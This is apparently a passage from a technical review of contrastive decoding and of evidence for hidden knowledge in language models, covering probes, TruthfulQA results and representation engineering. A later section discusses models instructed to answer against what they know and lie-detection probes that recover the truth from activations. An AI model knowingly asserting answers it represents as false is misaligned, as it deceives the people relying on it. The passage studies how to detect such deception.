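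Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, point out that divergence shows that two predictions disagree, but not which one is right. Their rule also compares the predictions' top probabilities. If the model is more confident with the passage than without it, the rule contrasts in the passage's favor; otherwise it mixes the two predictions, so the remembered answer keeps some weight. On questions that a model could answer from memory but whose passages were false, the share of right answers rose from below 6% to between 16% and 33%, so most still became wrong. A clearly written false passage can make a model very confident, and this rule would then strengthen the error.

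**Combining agreement and confidence.** Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, aim to protect right answers from passages that add nothing useful. At each token, their rule takes up to three steps:

1. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the top token without the passage leads the next by at least 0.30 in probability, use the prediction without the passage.
2. Otherwise, if the top token with the passage leads by at least 0.05, use the prediction with the passage.
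3. If neither condition holds, use a contrast.

One question was when the United States normalized relations with China. The model's own answer, January 1, 1979, was correct, but the passage mentioned an announcement in 1978. Both CAD and ordinary decoding with the passage gave "1978", while the three-step rule kept the correct date.

The contrast contributes little to this method. It determined only 1% to 2% of the tokens, and removing it changed accuracy by at most one point on four sets of 100 questions. Tao and Agrawal conclude that choosing between the two predictions matters more than blending them.

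The following results are from *Accept or Repair*, with the same measures as before.

| Rule | Repaired | Broken | Counterfactual score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale by disagreement (AdaCAD) | 9.4% | 3.9% | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Switch by entropy (COIECD) | 21.6% | 11.9% | +7.7 | −1.9 |
| Agreement and confidence (No-Worse CAD) | 1.2% | 0.9% | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Check the answer against the passage | 31.2% | 0.0% | +12.5 | +2.3 |

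Under the first three rules, overturning fewer correct answers also means fixing fewer wrong ones. Only the check against the passage improves on both counts, because it uses information about the answer that isn't in the model's probabilities.

### Choosing answers by confidence or by the passage

Lee and colleagues also tested three alternatives to the passage check for selecting which answers to replace. Each replaced the same number of answers with the same CAD outputs, so only the selection differed. One selected the answers with the lowest probability. Another asked the model whether the passage supported its answer, and the third used a separate model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

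On NQ-Swap, the passage check selected 99.5% of the answers that the model had given from memory, contradicting the passage. The other three signals selected 54% to 55%. This is better than the roughly 30% that random selection would have found, but it still misses nearly half of the errors that the contrast is supposed to repair.

Replacing only the least probable answers prevented most of the harm. On ordinary passages, CAD lowered the score by 2.1 points when it replaced every answer and raised it by 0.2 when it replaced only the least probable ones. The gain on NQ-Swap shrank from 5.5 points to 4.2. With the passage check, the score rose by 1.3 points on ordinary passages and 5.9 on NQ-Swap. A confidence rule is therefore better than contrasting every answer, but it leaves uncorrected many wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence.

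### Questions without a passage

A question like "What happens if you smash a mirror?" usually comes with no text to check the answer against. A rule for when to apply self-contrastive decoding can then rely only on the model's own predictions, which look the same whether the model is confident in a myth or a fact.

Scaling by disagreement may weaken the contrast where it could help. In the earlier mirror example where the model gives the myth as its false answer, any β above 0.14 puts the truth first. But if all the other answers count as a single option, the divergence between the two framings is only 0.07, which makes β about 0.06 and leaves the myth ahead. If the model instead follows both instructions correctly, giving the truth a probability of 0.90 under the correct framing and 0.05 under the incorrect one, the divergence is large and the contrast strong, even though the truth already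 ranks first without it.

Comparing the top answers under the two prompts doesn't reliably show when to apply the contrast either. If the top answer is the same, it may be a myth that the contrast could correct, or a truth so obvious that the model gives it even when asked for a falsehood, in which case the contrast could replace it with a wrong answer. The probabilities can be identical in the two cases, so no rule based on them alone can distinguish them.

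A confidence threshold has the same limit. The plausibility cutoff is already such a rule, since it switches the contrast off when one token is far ahead. A stricter threshold would protect more of the right answers the model is confident in, but it would also leave more confident myths uncorrected. It wouldn't protect right answers the model is unsure of. Asking the model to check its own answer is unlikely to do much better. In *Accept or Repair*, that check missed almost half of the answers the model gave from memory, even though the passage contradicting them was in the prompt.

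One way around this is to retrieve a passage and check the answer against it. The result depends on the source, because a passage that repeats the myth will support it. Retrieval also means the method no longer relies only on what the model has learned.

Even without a passage, a user can measure the harm in advance by testing the model on questions with known answers, similar to the ones it will face, and counting repairs and breakages at each β. The counts also show whether a gain could easily be due to chance. In the invented example at the start, the contrast changed the result on 13 questions. Chance alone would typically produce a net change of three or four, so a gain of three is no evidence that the method works.

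## What the contrast shows about knowledge inside the model

When the contrast corrects an answer to a question without a passage, neither prompt indicates which answer is true, and the weights haven't changed. The information that ranks the truth above the myth must therefore come from the model. This is the case for treating a successful contrast as evidence of hidden knowledge. The model repeats the myth when prompted normally, but the change in its answer probabilities when the prompt asks for a wrong answer suggests that it has information that distinguishes the two.

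The argument depends on how far the request moves each answer:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_+(\text{truth})}{p_-(\text{truth})} - \log\frac{p_+(\text{myth})}{p_-(\text{myth})}$$

In the mirror example where the model gives the myth as its false answer, the truth's probability falls from 0.35 to 0.10 and the myth's rises from 0.45 to 0.60, so Δ = 1.25 + 0.29 = 1.54. A positive Δ means the request lowered the truth's probability relative to the myth's. The request was the same for both answers, so the difference must come from something the model computes about the answers themselves.

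A positive Δ on one question is not evidence of knowledge, because a random disturbance would make Δ positive half the time. But if a model answered 100 questions falsely under the correct framing and Δ was positive on 70 of them, that would be evidence, since chance would typically give between 45 and 55. The test has to use questions that the model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues published a similar count for questions about photographs, but the main papers on TruthfulQA do not include one.

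Even a consistently positive Δ doesn't show that the model knows the truth. If the request raises the myth from 0.45 to 0.60 and leaves the truth at 0.35, Δ is still 0.29. The model may have learned that bad luck from broken mirrors is a superstition without learning what does happen when a mirror breaks. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) make the same point about classifiers that label single statements as true or false, noting that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't guarantee knowing the right one.

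A large negative Δ can also reflect a belief. When the model treats the myth as true and gives the truth as its false answer, Δ is −3.74. The model then separates the answers even more sharply, but in the wrong direction. At best, the contrast identifies what the model treats as true.

### Familiar phrases

A rival explanation is that the subtraction penalizes familiar phrases. Any odd prompt may make a model fall back on stock phrases, and many myths are stock phrases. Suppose that putting random words before the question lowers the probability of the true answer from 0.35 to 0.25 and raises that of the myth from 0.45 to 0.55. At β = 0.5, the true answer scores −0.36 and the myth −0.50, so the true answer wins even though no one asked the model for a wrong one.

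The control is to replace the incorrect framing with a neutral prompt, which keeps the question but doesn't mention right or wrong answers, and then with random words of the same length. Each version needs its own β, chosen on other questions, because a prompt that disturbs the model less may need a stronger contrast. Only the gain beyond these controls is evidence that the request for a falsehood matters. (Subtracting the neutral prompt could still reveal knowledge if the correct framing had raised the truth, but the incorrect framing would deserve no credit for it.)

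The closest published comparisons give mixed results. On the original LLaMA 7B, Jiang and colleagues got higher TruthfulQA scores with irrelevant words than with a misleading prompt. In the safety tests by Zhong and colleagues, a fluent reversed prompt beat random words by only one point.

Another check uses questions whose familiar answer is true, such as "What is the capital of France?" If the contrast lowers the score of "Paris" relative to rare false answers as much as it lowers the scores of myths relative to the truth, it is penalizing familiarity.

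### Careful and careless speakers

The training text includes writing by people who debunk superstitions and by people who repeat them. Perhaps the correct framing leads the model to imitate the first group and the incorrect framing the second. The "harmful" prompt for TruthfulQA made GPT-3 less truthful by showing it a conspiracy theorist's answers, without asking for false ones.

Under this explanation, the model still has some knowledge. To imitate a careful speaker talking about mirrors, it must have learned what careful speakers say about them, which is usually the truth. But a method that imitates careful speakers would repeat their errors, while one that reads what the model itself represents as true might still help when those speakers are wrong or when nobody has written about the question.

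A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying the speaker and the task independently. Four prompts would cover the combinations, with either a careful professor or a careless gossip trying to answer either correctly or incorrectly. If Δ depends mainly on the speaker, imitation explains the gain. If it depends mainly on the task, the model must be using some information about which answer is true, because a professor can't reliably lie about a fact without knowing it.

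Questions about obscure facts provide a simpler test. Careless people don't all give the same wrong answer about who wrote a little-known novel, so a gain on such questions would be hard to attribute to imitation. The closest evidence is discouraging. Instructive Decoding lowered the scores of three out of four models on the Wikipedia questions that Nguyen and colleagues used, though the instruction it subtracts need not ask for wrong answers.

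### Cues in the wording

The contrast could also favor answers with a certain wording, such as those that open with "No". The most direct control is to hide the question and rescore the same answers under both framings. Any remaining gain comes from the answers alone, although some of it could still reflect knowledge. This ambiguity does not arise with the questions by Namjoo and colleagues in which the cues point to the false answer.

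### Answers that rise without reaching first place

Bi and colleagues traced how a prompt moves an answer up the model's ranking. They used questions from the MQuAKE dataset and made-up statements that contradict the facts. For each question, they found the first token where the made-up answer differs from the true one, then recorded the logits and ranks of the competing tokens. The table shows four cases from Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after they added the made-up statement and a prompt to follow it.

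| True answer | Made-up answer | Logit, true | Logit, made-up | Rank, made-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bulgaria | 16.6 → 12.2 | 5.6 → 18.5 | 186 → 1 |
| Europe | Asia | 27.9 → 21.6 | 20.5 → 22.3 | 3 → 1 |
| Spanish | Arabic | 19.4 → 19.4 | 17.4 → 18.1 | 11 → 2 |
| Europe | Australia | 27.4 → 22.7 | 13.7 → 18.1 | 12 → 3 |

"Arabic" and "Australia" rise a lot, but greedy decoding still gives the remembered answer. Bi and colleagues call such cases "stubborn knowledge" and see the rise as a sign of a latent tendency that the contrast can bring out. On a set of stubborn questions, the contrast generally raised the probabilities of the made-up answers and ranked them first more often.

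The size of the remaining gap determines whether the contrast can help. After the prompt, "Spanish" is still 3.6 times as likely as "Arabic", a gap that subtraction could overcome. "Europe" is about a hundred times as likely as "Australia", so a plausibility cutoff of 0.1 would remove "Australia" before the subtraction.

Bi and colleagues also found that the negative prompt, which told the model to rely on its own knowledge, tended to make the remembered answer more likely but barely affected the made-up one. In this case, subtracting the negative prompt's scores therefore works mostly by penalizing the remembered answer.

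These results concern how the model follows a passage in its prompt. "Bulgaria" rose from 186th place to first because the prompt stated that a television writer, Marc Cherry, is a citizen of Bulgaria. That claim is false, and the model didn't hold it in its weights. The contrast pushes down the true answer. The trace does show that an answer can gain a lot of probability without appearing in the output, which the argument for hidden knowledge also requires. But it can't show that true answers do this when no passage supplies them.

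The same procedure would work on TruthfulQA without a passage. For each question the model gets wrong, a researcher could find the first token where the truth and the myth differ and record both tokens' ranks under a correct, a neutral and an incorrect framing. If the true token often ranked second under the correct framing, and fell several places under the incorrect framing but not the neutral one, familiarity would be a poor explanation.

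### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method. They take every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and count how often the correct one scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

External scores use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores can also use its activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

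One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The question has two correct and four incorrect answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ordinary probability scored the correct answer higher in three of these pairs. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, the probability of "True" was higher for the correct answer in five.

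The internal score ranked all eight correctly. It came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labeled answers to other questions, then tested it on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

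Self-contrastive decoding is an external score because it uses only token probabilities. Its success can't demonstrate hidden knowledge in the strict sense, which requires an internal score to beat the external ones. It can only show that the token probabilities contain more knowledge than the model's ordinary answers express, which is hidden knowledge in a looser sense. A successful contrast would also make the strict kind harder to demonstrate, because an internal score would have to beat the contrast too. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with ordinary probability, length-adjusted probability and the "True" score, but not with a contrast between two prompts, so their 40% gap might shrink if one were included.

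The "True" score beat the other two external scores for every model and type of question, so it would be a good baseline for self-contrastive decoding too. If asking a model whether each answer is true ranks the answers just as well, the contrast shows nothing about the model's knowledge that a direct question wouldn't.

When the model writes its own answers, the contrast probably can't recover some of the knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found. For 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Many such answers would fail the plausibility cutoff. The contrast could still rank them first if someone supplied them as options.

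A better ranking also doesn't always lead to much better answers. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples when it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

### Probes on misled models

Evidence from activations can also show whether a model keeps track of the truth while a prompt makes its output worse. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe for yes-or-no questions without using any labels. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and looked for a direction in the activations that assigned a probability of truth to each version. Their method, contrast-consistent search, minimizes

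$$\left(p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when either probability is close to zero. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their tendency to favor one option.

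In a further test, wrongly answered questions were placed before the prompt, much like the false examples in some incorrect framings. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the model's activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though its output had become less accurate.

This weakly supports one step of the argument from contrast to knowledge. Most of the other models weren't misled, so the main result comes from UnifiedQA. The ten datasets covered tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and none was about popular myths.

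A bigger problem is that Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that the models behaved much the same when the examples in the prefix had correct answers. They suggest that the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unlike the models' usual input. The prefix with correct answers is close to the neutral control that most tests of self-contrastive decoding lack, and the falsehoods seem to have made little difference here. An incorrect framing made of false examples could likewise work by disturbing the model.

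The probe that stayed accurate despite the misleading prefix used UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that processes the input. The accuracy of a probe on the decoder, which produces the output, fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. Self-contrastive decoding uses only the output, so it may miss information that a probe can find earlier in the model.

### Probes that find something other than truth

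Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the objective used by Burns and colleagues doesn't single out truth. A probe can achieve the best possible value by following any rule that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for one group, and does the reverse for the other, both terms of the objective are zero for every question.

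Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Many of the probes learned to detect which word had been added, and their accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to detect her opinion instead.

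The banana experiment doesn't carry over directly to self-contrastive decoding. A stray word in the question appears under both framings, so much of its effect should cancel. The model is also told what kind of difference to produce, because one prompt requests a true answer and the other a false one. The probe gets no such instruction, and Burns and colleagues had to decide afterward which side of it meant "true".

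The experiment with Alice is a more serious problem. An opinion that appears in both prompts might also cancel, but the two framings can each evoke a different speaker, and the subtraction keeps that difference. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many groups, including believers in various superstitions, because this helps predict what people write. A score could therefore be consistent and sensible while tracking the beliefs of an imagined speaker.

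They acknowledge that the probe may have tracked Alice's opinion, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one at the end of the prompt.

In another test, Alice answered correctly except when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values, matched her wrong answers about companies and were accurate on everything else. A test without texts about companies would have made these probes look like truth detectors. Similarly, good results on familiar myths don't show what the contrast would do on questions the imagined careful speaker gets wrong.

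### The same two prompts inside the model

*Representation Engineering* (2023) uses nearly the same pair of prompts as self-contrastive decoding but does the subtraction inside the model. It runs the model on the same input with "Give a truthful answer" and with "Give an untruthful answer", and subtracts the second run's activations from the first's. It then adds the difference, called a contrast vector, to the activations while the model scores the answers. The table compares this method with others on Llama 2 chat models, using MC1 scores from TruthfulQA.

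| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Ask the model how truthful each answer is | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| Add one fixed honesty direction | 34.1 | 42.4 | not reported |
| Add a contrast vector for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 | not reported |
| Read a truthfulness direction (best of three) | 58.9 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

The contrast vector gained 17 points on the 7-billion-parameter model, while Bi and colleagues gained 9 on the same model by subtracting token probabilities. The setups differ, but the comparison suggests that some of the useful difference between the prompts gets lost before the output.

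The paper also reports that telling the models to be more truthful didn't raise their ordinary MC1 scores. If the same is true of the prompts Bi and colleagues used, the subtraction accounts for more of their gain on Llama 2. But on the original LLaMA, a correct framing alone accounted for more than half of the gain.

Adding the contrast vector changes the model's answers, which is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. But it doesn't rule out imitation, because a vector that made the model write like a careful speaker would also raise MC1. Every method the paper used to change the models' behavior relied on prompts about truth, so the results don't show what a vector from two unrelated prompts would do.

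*Representation Engineering* distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. It attributes the models' low ordinary scores largely to dishonesty, meaning that they know the right answer but give a different one. That is a strong conclusion to draw from text scoring, because a model can assign a high probability to a common superstition without asserting it.

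The result for the 70-billion-parameter model supports this simpler reading. Its MC1 score rose from 29.9 with text scoring to 59.2 when it was asked to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words, so most of the knowledge that text scoring missed could be elicited by asking. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only a point from the same question, but a direction in its activations reached 58.9, which makes it the stronger evidence for knowledge that is hard to elicit by asking. However, the paper used a few labeled examples to choose that direction's layer and sign, and TruthfulQA's surface cues could also have raised the score.

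### Recognizing an answer and giving another

Asking for wrong answers is supposed to work because a model that knows the right answer can avoid it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, examined the internals of models that had been told to avoid the right answer. The method borrows from a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to the true one.

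Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and took the activations at the last token of each option. For questions the model answers correctly, the average difference between the correct option's activations and those of the other options gives a direction. On a new question, the option furthest along this direction is the one the model "recognizes".

Eight models from five families were told to answer against what they knew. The correct option could still be read from their activations 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. So when a model knows a fact but gives a wrong answer on request, the correct answer can usually still be read from its activations.

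But on questions that the models didn't know, where the contrast would have to help, the same method found the correct option only 28% to 40% of the time. Dingeto's results suggest that, on exam questions at least, models recognize few of the answers they fail to give. Popular myths could be different, because a model has often read both the myth and its correction. Gekhman and colleagues did find hidden knowledge on questions that models got wrong, but they used a probe trained for that purpose and a different kind of question.

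Dingeto's controls would also suit self-contrastive decoding. One tests for surface cues by predicting the correct option from the text of the options alone. For a model trained to hide its knowledge, this method was right 30% of the time, while predictions from the model's activations were right 82% of the time. The gap was much smaller when models wrote their own answers to trivia questions, with 68% for text alone and 74% for activations. Dingeto notes that the correct answer to a factual question is often also the candidate most relevant to the question.

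Another control tests whether a probe detects the model's belief or its output. With only two options, a probe can find the truth in a lying model by detecting which option the model is about to give and choosing the other. One such probe reached 98.5%, but it fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on deceptive ones, while the recognition-based method still worked.

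The contrast allows the same shortcut. If the model usually complies with a request for a wrong answer, penalizing that answer will favor the truth on two-option questions whose answers it knows. A test of hidden knowledge therefore has to leave those questions out.

In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, recognition was strongest at layer 24 of 43, then fell near the output, back toward the level for unknown questions. This fits the results from UnifiedQA and is another reason to think that token probabilities reveal less than the activations do.

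### Asking in more than two ways

Two prompts are a small sample of a model's behavior. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use many more to decide whether a model has access to a fact. They ask each question in 30 wordings, with several instructions and decoding settings, and without hints. If the first answer is wrong but any other attempt is right, they classify the error as a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model can reach the fact but applies it inconsistently. If every attempt is confidently wrong, they call the error a confabulation and take the fact to be absent or inaccessible.

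In a test of 14 methods for detecting or reducing errors, those meant to correct answers worked far better on semantic illusions. This suggests that the repairs made by self-contrastive decoding should be concentrated on questions that the model can answer under some other wording. Testing this requires first identifying those questions without using the contrast in any of the attempts. Otherwise, every answer that the contrast repairs would count as accessible by definition.

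A single right answer among many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, 30 attempts will include at least one right answer 79% of the time. A stricter test would check whether right answers come up more often than guessing predicts.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a single number that should predict a model's responses to many kinds of request. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts to ask for probabilities, yes-or-no decisions or bets. They estimated the belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

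For the most capable models, the estimated belief ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models did much worse. If this holds for older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, they may have no single belief about a myth for the contrast to uncover, and may favor the truth under one request and the myth under another.

The same approach could test whether the contrast score reflects a belief or a style of speaking. If it reflects a belief, it should better predict whether the model would bet on an answer or rate it as likely. Passing the test would show that the model is consistent, but a model that firmly believes a myth would be just as consistent.

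A repaired answer should also stay correct when the question is reworded. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how much a model's activations shift when the same question is presented with different phrasing, format, context or language. Among questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered correctly in their original form, accuracy on new versions was 83.8% when the activations were stable and 66.3% when they weren't. Larger models weren't always more stable. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter one (81.1% versus 78.4%) but had a lower stability score (0.480 versus 0.545).

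The test shows that a single correct answer can have unstable support inside the model. Because it started from correct answers, it doesn't show that stable activations accompany hidden correct answers. If a contrast corrects the answer to a question in one wording but fails in most others, it is probably responding to the wording.

Comparing models would show whether the signal is specific to the model that produces it. A probe on one model's activations might predict which questions that model will get right. If a probe on a different model's activations predicts this equally well, the signal may reflect only how difficult the questions are or how plausible the answers look. The contrast score can be checked the same way. If it is specific to a model, it should predict that model's behavior under new prompts better than another model's score does.
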